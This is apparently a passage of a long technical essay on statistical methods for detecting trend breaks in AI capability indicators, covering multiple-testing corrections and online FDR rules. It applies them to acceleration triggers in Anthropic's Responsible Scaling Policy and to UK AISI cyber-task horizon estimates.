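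Correlated errors make false alarms occur in groups. If every pair of the 20 indicators had errors correlated at 0.8, the chance of at least one false alarm in a single round of one-sided tests would fall from 64% to about 19%. The expected number of false alarms would still be one, so a round with any false alarms would have about five on average. With errors this correlated, alarms from five indicators in the same quarter may all reflect a single chance event, so they are weaker evidence of a real trend break than they seem.

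### Choosing after seeing the data

An analyst can run many tests without noticing. Suppose an analyst looks at charts of 20 indicators, sees one bend sharply, tests only that one and gets a p-value of 0.01. If nothing has changed and the indicators are independent, the smallest of 20 p-values is 0.01 or less 18% of the time. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the chosen indicator would need a p-value of about 0.0026 or less.

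Choices about one indicator multiply in the same way. Five benchmarks, three possible start dates and a choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale make 30 analyses, and trying several but reporting only the clearest raises the chance of a false alarm. The 30 results share most of their data, so they count as fewer than 30 independent tests, just as the 20 indicators with errors correlated at 0.8 counted as about four. No simple formula gives the right number, but a simulation can. The analyst generates artificial data for all five benchmarks with no trend break and realistic shared errors, runs all 30 analyses on each artificial set and records the clearest result.

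Martin and colleagues do this for the choice of break date, testing seven candidate dates each day and keeping the smallest p-value. They also found that the smallest p-value falls by chance more often on dates at either end of the search window than on dates in the middle, because the end dates are less correlated with the others. A best-fitting break at either end of the search window is therefore weaker evidence than one in the middle with the same p-value.

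Simulation works only if analysts remember every option. Those who don't can still test the claim on models released after they made their choice, as with the 2026 scores that followed Epoch's hinge. Publishing the results that went the other way also helps. Epoch reported all four of its measures, including the one that showed no speed-up, so readers could count the tests.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

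Analysts commonly use two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm across all the series tested. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of declared breaks that are false, counted as zero when the analyst declares none. Controlling the family-wise rate at 5% means that at least 19 times in 20, none of the declared breaks is false. An FDR of 5% allows a mistake or two in a long list.

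The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR). *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) states the procedure in terms of ordered p-values. With K tests and a permitted FDR of α, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank s at which the p-value is at most s × α / K, and declares a break in the series at ranks 1 through s.

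The table applies both methods at 5% to eight invented indicators. Bonferroni's cutoff is 0.05/8, or 0.00625, for all of them.

| Rank | Indicator | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.001 | 0.00625 | break | break |
| 2 | C | 0.006 | 0.0125 | break | break |
| 3 | E | 0.020 | 0.01875 | – | break |
| 4 | G | 0.024 | 0.025 | – | break |
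| 5 | H | 0.041 | 0.03125 | – | – |
| 6 | D | 0.20 | 0.0375 | – | – |
| 7 | A | 0.34 | 0.04375 | – | – |
| 8 | F | 0.60 | 0.05 | – | – |

Without correction, the analyst would declare five breaks. Bonferroni reduces this to two and Benjamini–Hochberg to four. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, indicator E misses its cutoff, but the analyst still declares a break in E because G, which has the next-larger p-value, meets its cutoff. Small p-values elsewhere in the list therefore make it easier to declare a break in a borderline series.

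Bonferroni is valid however the tests depend on one another. The basic Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee assumes independence, and Bartroff and Song note that arbitrary dependence weakens it by a logarithmic factor. For K series, the usual correction divides every cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 2.7 for eight series and 3.6 for twenty. With that correction, only B in the table still passes its cutoff.

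Bartroff and Song extend the procedure to data that arrive over time, letting the analyst stop following a series once there is enough evidence to decide either way. Clinical trial organisers do the same when they drop one outcome and keep measuring the rest. The method suits a study with an end, but someone watching AI indicators can't permanently accept "no change", because a break may come next quarter.

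### When the tests arrive one at a time

Both methods need all the p-values at once, but an analyst who tests one benchmark this month and another next month must decide each time without knowing the later results. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) describes this problem for public databases, which many researchers query independently without anyone knowing how many hypotheses they will test. The same problem applies to public datasets of AI scores.

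The simplest remedy is alpha-spending. The analyst starts with a total significance level of 5% and gives each new test part of what is left, so that the levels never add up to more than 5%. This controls the family-wise error rate, but the levels soon become tiny.

Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed alpha-investing in 2008 to replenish the budget. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) explains that the analyst starts with wealth of at most α, uses some of it on each test and gains more with every discovery. A test at level a that finds nothing reduces the wealth by a/(1 − a). Discoveries can add to the wealth because the FDR is the expected share of discoveries that are false, so more discoveries allow for more false ones.

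Foster and Stine proved control only of a modified rate, the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries plus a constant, usually 1. That rate can differ greatly from the FDR. Suppose an analyst declares one false break one time in ten and 20 real breaks the rest of the time. The FDR is 10%, but the modified rate is about 0.5%. According to *SAFFRON* (2018), the guarantee is weaker because the original rule spends a fraction of current wealth on each test, so an extra early discovery does not always make later tests easier.

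LORD, a rule by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari, fixes in advance how the budget will be paid out. Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan (2020), in *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses*, give the formula for an improved version called LORD++:

level of test t = W₀ × γ(t) + (α − W₀) × γ(t − r₁) + α × [γ(t − r₂) + γ(t − r₃) + …]

Here W₀ is the starting budget, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the positions of the first, second and later discoveries. The sequence γ(1), γ(2), … never increases and sums to 1. The starting budget and each reward are therefore spread over successive tests, with the largest share first, and the total allocated never exceeds the total earned.

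The next table shows the results of testing the eight indicators in alphabetical order, with α = 0.05, W₀ = 0.025 and γ(j) = 1/(j(j + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on.

| Test | p-value | LORD++ level | LORD++ result | Budget left | SAFFRON level | SAFFRON result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.0125 | – | 0.0125 | 0.0063 | – |
| B | 0.001 | 0.0042 | break | 0.0333 | 0.0063 | break |
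| C | 0.006 | 0.0146 | break | 0.0688 | 0.0125 | break |
| D | 0.20 | 0.0304 | – | 0.0383 | 0.0250 | – |
| E | 0.020 | 0.0113 | – | 0.0271 | 0.0250 | break |
| F | 0.60 | 0.0060 | – | 0.0211 | 0.0375 | – |
| G | 0.024 | 0.0038 | – | 0.0173 | 0.0125 | – |
| H | 0.041 | 0.0026 | – | 0.0147 | 0.0125 | – |

Under LORD++, test A uses half the starting budget and finds nothing. Test B is run at a level of 0.0042 and makes a discovery, which adds 0.025 to the budget. Most of test C's level of 0.0146 comes from that addition, and without it C would have had a level of 0.0021 and failed. The discovery at C adds another 0.05, and test D then gets the highest level of the run, 0.0304, but finds nothing. By test G the level is down to 0.0038, and the analyst misses an indicator that Benjamini–Hochberg would have declared a discovery.

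SAFFRON counts a test against the error budget only if its p-value is above a threshold λ, which the analyst sets to 0.5 here. Half of all unchanged series have p-values above 0.5, so counting those tests double accounts for all the unchanged series on average. All levels start out smaller by a factor of 1 − λ, but the instalments shrink only after a test that counts. In this run only F counts, so the level at test E is still 0.025. SAFFRON works best when many of the series have really changed. Seven of the eight p-values here are below 0.5, which suggests that many have, though a shared error could produce the same pattern.

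The results depend heavily on the order of testing. If the same eight indicators are tested in reverse, LORD++ flags none of them, because its significance level has shrunk to 0.0004 by the time it reaches B, whose p-value is 0.001. SAFFRON flags only B. In slow-moving fields, the order mostly reflects which benchmark someone happened to test first.

### Overlapping tests and old discoveries

The FDR guarantees for LORD++ and SAFFRON assume independent p-values, but p-values from AI indices are not independent. Zrnic and colleagues proved that an older rule, LOND, controls the FDR when tests are positively dependent, as they probably are when indices share tasks and models. LOND sets the level for test t at α × γ(t), multiplied by the number of discoveries so far, or by 1 if there are none. In the run above, LOND detects only B.

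Tests may also overlap, because testing a series for a break can take a year or more and an analyst may start other tests before the first one ends. Zrnic and colleagues define a new test's conflict set as the earlier tests that are unfinished or share data with it. Their algorithms set the new test's level as if no test in that set will find a break. If each test in the table overlapped with the next, B's discovery would come too late to raise C's level, and LORD++ would find one break instead of two.

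Ignoring unfinished tests is riskier. In a simulation by Zrnic and colleagues, the plain LORD rule kept the false discovery rate (FDR) within its 5% target only when at least 40% of the null hypotheses tested were false. When all the tests overlap, the versions that account for unfinished tests reduce to alpha-spending. Online FDR rules therefore offer almost no benefit to someone who starts 20 charts on the same day and runs them all for years.

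The modified rate that Foster and Stine used has one practical advantage. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if several teams each control it with their own algorithms, the combined list of discoveries keeps the guarantee, which is not true of the ordinary FDR. This is relevant to AI progress because several organisations track it separately and readers combine their claims.

Gang, Sun and Wang (2020), in *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control*, discuss two problems that arise over a long record. "Alpha-death" happens when the error budget runs out and testing has to stop. "Piggybacking" happens when past discoveries make room for careless tests. After nineteen sound discoveries, an analyst could declare a twentieth break on no evidence, and at most 5% of the declared breaks would be false.

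Decaying memory, which Ramdas and colleagues proposed in 2017, addresses both problems by reducing the weight of old decisions. If each new test multiplies earlier weights by 0.9, a discovery made 20 tests ago counts for about 12% as much as a new one. Old failures lose weight too, so a rule that has run out of budget can start again. For AI indicators, it would make sense to discount by calendar time, since a speed-up found in 2024 is no reason to accept weaker evidence of another in 2027.

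Gang and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each declared break is false and keep the average of these probabilities below α. At a 5% level, declaring a break with a 1% chance of being false leaves room to declare a later one with a 9% chance. A break with less than a 5% chance of being false can always be declared, so testing never halts. The method has to learn the share of real changes from the stream, and their illustration used 5,000 tests. With a few dozen indicators, that share would have to come from a prior, as in a Bayesian changepoint model.

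### Stopping at the first alarm

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that under continuous monitoring, any procedure with a finite average run length has a worst-case FDR of one. Such a procedure is certain to raise an alarm eventually, even if no series ever changes. If the analyst stops at that alarm and reports it, every break in the report is false. Even a rule that takes 10,000 observations on average to raise its first false alarm has an FDR and a family-wise error rate of one at that moment.

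The result does not make monitoring useless, since an alarm that takes 10,000 quiet observations to appear is plainly better than one that takes ten. It shows that the FDR ignores waiting time. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore divide the error by the expected time spent monitoring and call the result error over patience:

error over patience = the largest possible value of (error rate when monitoring stops) / (expected number of checks until then)

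The maximum covers all possible break dates and every stopping rule that uses only the data so far and has a finite expected duration. If an analyst keeps the FDR version of this ratio at 0.01 and expects to monitor for ten checks, the FDR is at most 10%, whatever their reason for stopping. For 25 checks, the limit is 25%. The analyst can therefore set the level by dividing the acceptable error by the expected number of checks. A level of 0.01 also guarantees an average of at least 100 checks, or 25 years of quarterly checks, before the first false alarm on any indicator.

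### E-values and e-detectors

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The standard example is the likelihood ratio of two fixed hypotheses. When nothing has changed, any e-value has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. For tests that arrive one by one, *e-GAI* (2025) adapts LORD and SAFFRON to e-values.

An e-detector adapts the e-value to continuous monitoring. It starts at zero, and if nothing has changed, its average value when monitoring stops is at most the average number of observations taken by then. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic meets this definition. Each step adds 1 and then multiplies by a likelihood ratio that averages 1 when nothing has changed, so the expected value grows by one per observation. The CUSUM also qualifies when written as a likelihood ratio rather than its logarithm.

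Dandapanthula and Ramdas combine these detectors with the Benjamini–Hochberg idea in a rule they call e-d-BH. With K series and level α, the analyst sorts the detector values from largest to smallest, finds the largest r for which the r-th value is at least

K / (α × r)

and declares the top r series. For 20 series at level 0.01, that is 2,000/r. A lone series must reach 2,000. Two together need 1,000 each, five need 400, ten need 200, and all twenty need only 100.

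Suppose the five largest values are 900, 700, 520, 450 and 410, and the rest are below 100. The first four fall below their thresholds of 2,000, 1,000, 667 and 500, but the fifth exceeds its threshold of 400, so the analyst declares all five.

The proof is as follows. If the analyst declares changes in r series, each of those series has a detector value M of at least K/(αr), so 1/r ≤ αM/K. Each false declaration adds 1/r to the false share, so that share is at most α/K times the sum of M over the unchanged series. There are at most K unchanged series, and for each one the expected value of M is at most the expected monitoring time. The FDR is therefore at most α times the expected monitoring time, which is the error-over-patience limit.

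No step requires the series to be independent of one another, which is an advantage for AI indices, but each detector must remain valid for someone who can see all the series. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give the example of a second series that always shows the first one's next value. An analyst watching both could stop at a moment when the first series is about to look unusual. AI indices come close to this when two evaluators rely on the same problems and one publishes a new model's score weeks before the other. Errors in the baseline also break the condition, as do lasting errors such as a batch of easy tasks that favours every new model.

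The simpler alternative, e-d-Bonferroni, requires 2,000 from every series however many others are rising. It limits the expected number of false declarations instead of their share. In simulations with 100 series, a half-sigma shift and an error budget of 5% over 400 observations, the analysts recorded how long each method took to identify 80% of the changed series:

| Method | False alarm within 400 observations if nothing changes | Delay, 10 series changed | Delay, 50 series changed |
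|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, no correction for the number of series | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |

The correction for 100 series delays e-d-BH by 24 observations when ten series change but by only nine when half of them do.

### Fixed dates and moving windows

An older approach controls the FDR on each date separately. In 2013 Axel Gandy and Din-Houn Lau published a method that turns each CUSUM value into a p-value, using the distribution the chart would have had on that date without a change, and applies Benjamini–Hochberg. When Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested it on 100 unchanged series with a 5% target, the FDR was 4.7% to 5.4% at the three dates they checked. But when they stopped each run at its first declaration, the FDR was 91%, because a 5% risk on each date adds up over 400 dates. Dividing the 5% by 400 fixed this, but the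 first declaration then came about 38 observations after a change in 50 series, compared with 29 for e-d-BH.

Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, also control the FDR on each date. Their guarantee allows dependence between series and over time, whereas Gandy and Lau's requires independent series. They divide the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic by the number of observations t, which makes it an ordinary e-value, and compare the r-th largest value with K/(αr). The undivided statistic must therefore reach K × t/(αr), a threshold that rises as monitoring continues.

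Their method also lets series leave and join, as long as the total never exceeds a fixed K and the choice of series doesn't depend on future data. This matters for AI, where benchmarks saturate and evaluators replace them. Under the second condition, an analyst can drop a benchmark because it has reached its ceiling, but if they add one because its published history already shows a bend, monitoring must start with the next model.

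Martin and colleagues' moving window is the easiest criterion to explain. For AI indicators, the window might be any period of 12 months. In their simulations of one series with a permitted false alarm rate of 20% over 14 days, a cutoff set by simulation gave false alarms in 22% of runs, compared with 11% for Bonferroni and 31% for an unadjusted 5% test. For a one-sigma shift, the simulated cutoff raised an alarm within the window in 57% of runs and Bonferroni in 45%. They tested one set of data at a time, but an analyst can extend the method to a panel by simulating all the indicators together, with plausible correlations, and recording the most extreme result in the window.

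### A panel of 10 to 50 slow indicators

The right criterion depends on when the analyst reports. Online FDR rules suit many separate tests that each end before the next begins, such as one retrospective test for each benchmark with enough history. Control on fixed dates suits an annual review held on 31 December that lists every series with a break. Most people who watch AI indicators publish when something happens, so only error over patience and the moving window give them enough protection.

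Controlling the FDR allows a few false alarms, but that helps little in a panel this small. If a report names only one series, the share of false alarms in it is either zero or 100%, so the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. The allowance helps when a general speed-up moves many indicators together, and e-d-BH then automatically requires less evidence for each one.

The next table compares the delays for 20 indicators checked quarterly. It uses the earlier example of an index that gains 8.3 points a year with noise of 1.5 points. It assumes that the baseline is known, that growth changes after five years of monitoring, and that the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is at zero at that point. If growth rises to 15.5 points a year, the statistic reaches 2, 20 and 469 at the first three releases, as before, and 34,600 at the fourth. If growth rises by only a third, the statistic reaches 41 at the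 fourth release, 255 at the fifth, 2,470 at the sixth and 37,800 at the seventh.

| Criterion for the panel | Protection if nothing changes | Value needed | Delay, growth nearly doubles | Delay, growth rises by a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | A false alarm about every 2 years | 100 | 9 months | 15 months |
| Moving window | 20% chance of a false alarm in any year | About 200 | 9 months | 15 months |
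| Error over patience of 0.01, five series rising together | At least 25 years between false alarms on average | 400 each | 9 months | 18 months |
| Error over patience of 0.01, one series | The same | 2,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| FDR of 10% on each fixed date, one series | At most a 10% chance of a false entry on a given date | About 5,000 | 12 months | 21 months |
| FDR of 10% whenever monitoring stops, one series | At most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm | About 92,000 | 15 months | 24 months |

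The first two rows assume independent indicators. The last row describes another of Dandapanthula and Ramdas's methods, which avoids their impossibility result by accepting an infinite run length. The method gives less weight to later break dates, so detecting a break takes more evidence the longer the analyst has been watching. The value shown assumes that evidence is counted from the true break.

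These delays differ by months, but the protection against false alarms differs greatly. After a change of slope, evidence grows faster with each release, so a threshold 20 times higher delays the alarm by one release, or about three months. After a lasting jump in level, evidence grows at a constant rate, so a higher threshold would add a longer delay. Going from 10 indicators to 50 raises the evidence threshold for a single series to raise an alarm alone at level 0.01 from 1,000 to 5,000. If growth nearly doubles, the alarm comes at the fourth release for both panels. If growth rises by a third, it comes one release later for the larger panel.

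Error over patience suits such a panel best. It remains valid when the analyst reports at the first alarm, needs no estimate of the correlations, and allows several moderate signals to raise an alarm together. Its weak point is that it assumes a known baseline. When the trend is fitted to eight releases, the analyst still has to set the thresholds by simulating the whole procedure, and baseline error will probably delay detection more than the correction for 20 series does.

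The count K has to include every indicator the analyst looked at. If the 20 in the panel are the most interesting of 60, a lone series has to reach 6,000, not 2,000. Near-duplicates also raise the threshold, since each one increases K without adding information. Replacing 20 overlapping indices with eight distinct ones would lower the threshold for a lone series to 800. It would also make the alarms easier to interpret, because one lucky model can push five versions of the same index to 400 together.

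## Trend breaks as triggers in AI safety policy

A speed-up in AI progress is one of the triggers in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic would reach its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically because AI was automating AI research. Anthropic counts the acceleration as dramatic if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling.

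Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would give in two. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so a doubled rate would give an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity does not count, because the rate of progress may much less than double.

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work, systematically test its models' alignment, and have at least one outside expert review its risk reports. Anthropic (2026) says it may also pause development whenever it considers a pause appropriate, even if the policy does not require one.

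Anthropic has changed its baseline since 2024. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the October 2024 threshold would have been reached if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Effective training compute combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, so an outsider with good compute estimates could have checked the threshold. The current baseline is the progress Anthropic would expect without AI's help, which nobody can observe. It is closer to the danger Anthropic has in mind, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, but it is much harder to test.

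### Four claims in one trigger

Anthropic reaches the threshold through acceleration only if the trend has broken, the new pace is at least twice the old one, the change lasts, and AI caused it. Each condition needs different evidence.

The ECI data support a trend break in 2024 but leave the size of the speed-up uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times. If there was a break and the uncertainty is roughly normal on a log scale, the rate of progress almost certainly rose, but the chance that it at least doubled is only 40 to 50%. A policy triggered by a doubling should therefore specify whether the best estimate or the lower end of the interval has to reach 2. With this much uncertainty, the lower end would reach 2 only if the best estimate were at least about 3.1.

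The size of a speed-up also depends on the baseline window, so one that looks borderline against a recent baseline can look large against an older one. METR measured Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up in October 2026 against a period that began in March 2024, so nearly all of that baseline came after the ECI's break. If the two measures were comparable, Anthropic's pace in October would be about 3.5 times the pace before 2024.

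### Anthropic's slope ratio

In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the model) introduced a way to measure acceleration. The method adapts Epoch AI's index, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fits two straight lines to its own frontier models and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It places the break at each of the three models before the newest one, rather than searching for the best break date, and reports all three ratios, which ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

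One unusually strong model can produce nearly all of that range. In a later statement, which a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes, Anthropic put the old trend at 13.6 index points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. That is about 5.1 months of progress at the old pace. If every earlier model lay on the old line, then

slope ratio = 1 + 5.1 / (months from the break to the new model)

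Placing the break two months before Mythos Preview gives a ratio of 3.6, four months gives 2.3 and six months gives 1.9. The ratio exceeds 2 whenever the analyst places the break less than about five months before the model. It is therefore weak evidence of whether progress doubled, because the same gap can give a ratio above or below 2 depending on the date chosen.

Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio was stable. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. This check is a useful safeguard against false alarms, but Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, and few of its benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

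Anthropic uses the measurement mainly to rule out acceleration, reasoning that if capabilities have not accelerated, AI cannot have accelerated them. This reasoning holds only if the test would have detected an acceleration. Suppose the baseline has eight quarterly models with noise of 1.5 points, and the pace then doubles from 13.6 points a year. With a t-statistic threshold of 3.1, a hinge test would detect the change about 60% of the time after two more releases and almost always after four. A negative result six months after a possible doubling would therefore cut the odds that it had happened by only a little more than half.

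### Did the bend last, and did AI cause it?

The next models gave mixed evidence on whether the change had persisted. Claude Opus 4.7 was one point above the old trend, within the error bars, and Opus 4.8 was also on trend. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, both above the trend. It did not see a further change in slope but called the evidence inconclusive.

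By a rough calculation, the data fit a jump better than a lasting change of slope. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130. If the old trend line passes near that point, Opus 5 is about 4 points above the line. If the pace had doubled and stayed doubled, the 5.8-point gap in April would have grown to about 10 points by late July. But the 95% interval for Opus 5 is 158.0 to 167.3, so this evidence is weak.

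The slope ratio uses only frontier models, so most of these results could not affect it. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview and left the ratio unchanged. Opus 5 had nominally the highest score so far, but Anthropic also treated it as a non-frontier model because it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. Excluding Opus 5 probably made little difference. It came out more than a month after Mythos 5 and gained less than a month's progress at the old pace, so including it would have lowered the later slope slightly.

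For Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upwards but gave four reasons to think AI had not doubled the pace of progress. Its strongest evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances, who said the AI models of the time had not helped much. Anthropic could not publish the details, but it shared more with outside reviewers. It also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed.

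Capability trends are also seriously limited as triggers because they can show that a model accelerated research only after the next models exist. Any speed-up in building Mythos Preview, for example, came from earlier models, so the model's own effect on research would appear only in its successors.

The last reason is that progress rises less than productivity does. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this raised overall progress less than twofold, and that a doubling would need roughly ten times as much uplift. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, those figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, so a fourfold uplift speeds progress by only about 30%. With an exponent of 0.5, the same uplift would double the pace. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the exponent,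 which is hard to measure.

In a July 2026 METR *Note*, Thomas Kwa argued that Anthropic's report of eight times as much merged code per person implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive. This is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, because the threshold concerns the pace of progress rather than individual productivity. If progress scales with output to the power of 0.19, even eight times the output would speed progress by less than 50%.

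Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, but it was less confident than for any earlier model. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, because it saw no "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" and the model was not close to replacing researchers. That wording is stricter than the policy, which also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen, requires only that automation plausibly played a large role, and does not use the word "sustained". Waiting to see whether a speed-up lasts also conflicts with Anthropic's stated aim of triggering early in a feedback loop.

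### The UK's cyber task horizon

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced a similar decision with less at stake, because it had no formal trigger. It measures how long a cybersecurity task, in expert time, AI models can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives the history of its estimates:

| Date | What AISI concluded |
|---|---|
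| November 2025 | The horizon doubles every 8 months |
| February 2026 | It has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are well above both trends, but it is too early to call a new one |

The 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so it did not depend on a single result.

Each revision also changed the baseline for the next decision. A doubling time of 4.7 months is a 1.7-fold speed-up over one of 8 months. Once AISI adopted 4.7 months as its trend, it could judge new models only against the faster pace. A trigger that compares each estimate with the previous one could miss a large acceleration that happens in small steps.

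By May the suite could no longer measure the best models. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. With only six tasks, a model that could solve 80% of such tasks would solve them all about a quarter of the time. The results also put almost no upper limit on the models' ability.

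Waiting for another release would therefore not have shown whether the models were outliers, a single jump, or the start of a faster trend, because in all three cases the next strong model could also score near 100% on this suite. AISI is building harder tests, but a new suite may show a break of its own, as METR's did in January.

Other measures support the faster pace but not a further break. AISI calculated that METR's software horizons doubled every 4.2 months, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports separate work by Lyptus Research, which found that cyber horizons have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. As with METR's fit from 2024, finding different slopes in two windows is not a test for a break.

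I think AISI was right not to announce a new trend, and it did not need to confirm one before telling organisations to invest in basic security immediately. That advice is sound at either pace, since the horizon would grow eightfold in two years at the slower pace and in 14 months at the faster one.

### What the two errors cost

A false alarm can make a developer divert staff, delay a release or lose ground to competitors. Repeated false alarms also make people less likely to act on a real one. Missing a real doubling leaves safeguards behind, and the gap grows each month. If acting wrongly costs F and failing to act on a real change costs M, acting has the lower expected cost when

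probability that the change is real > F / (F + M)

This rule is simpler than Shiryaev's stopping rule because it treats the choice as a single decision, with no option of waiting for more data. The developer should act once the probability that the break is real reaches 10% if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, or 50% if they are equally harmful.

The probability falls quickly when all four claims must hold. Suppose, using invented figures, that a break is 95% likely, a doubling is 40% likely given a break, persistence is 60% likely given a doubling, and AI is 40% likely to be the cause given the first three. The probability of all four is then 9%. If automation only has to be a plausible cause, as in Anthropic's policy, the first three are enough and the probability is 23%. A developer who waits until all four are well established will probably act very late.

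Supporters of a low threshold can argue that, because of the feedback loop, developers will have less time to respond once AI has clearly doubled the pace of research. They can add that several responses in Anthropic's plan, such as better logs and outside review, are useful even after a false alarm.

One argument for a high threshold is that a low one could cause false alarms. A single strong model can push the slope ratio above 2, and new hardware or more staff can speed up progress without any feedback loop. Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

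For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees were split on whether regulatory "red lines" were a good idea, but almost all favoured transparency measures. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so their views may not be typical.

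More burdensome responses should have higher thresholds. For example, evidence of a break could trigger extra measurement, and a probable doubling could trigger outside review. Burdensome restrictions would also need evidence about the break's persistence and cause. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding responses may be sensible.

### Rules fixed in advance

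A developer that runs its own test also chooses the benchmarks and the break date, and it pays for any alarm. Even with good intentions, it can easily find reasons to dismiss an inconvenient result. Writing down the rule before the next model exists removes most of that freedom. For an index like Anthropic's, the rule might be:

| What the rule states | Example | Problem it avoids |
|---|---|---|
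| Series | A fixed list of benchmarks, and every major model, including unreleased ones | Choosing tests or models after seeing their scores |
| Vintage | A saved copy of all scores on each release date, with old models rerun on any new benchmark | Mistaking a revision for a break |
| Baseline window | The eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, fixed until the alarm is settled | Absorbing the change into the baseline |
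| Threshold | A best estimate of at least 2 for outside review, and a lower bound of at least 2 for restrictions | Arguing later about what "double" means |
| Confirming releases | Two more frontier models, the first within six months | Acting on one outlier or waiting indefinitely |

The series should include unreleased models because companies may keep their best ones for themselves. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

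In 2026, the definition of a confirming release would have determined whether the alarm over Mythos Preview stood. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 would have ended it if any major model counted, but if only frontier models counted, Mythos 5 would have supported it in June. Either definition is defensible, but only if it is chosen before the scores are known.

Confirmations are also weaker evidence than they appear when models share tasks, because the models' errors can be correlated. If each model has a 5% chance of exceeding a limit by luck, two independent models both exceed it 0.25% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both exceed it about 2.5% of the time.

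The rule should also set a deadline for deciding, because at four frontier releases a year, waiting for two more takes about six months. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI would advance as much in those six months as it used to in a year. Before adopting a rule, a developer can run it on every past release date, as Anthropic did with its index, and count how often it would have raised an alarm.
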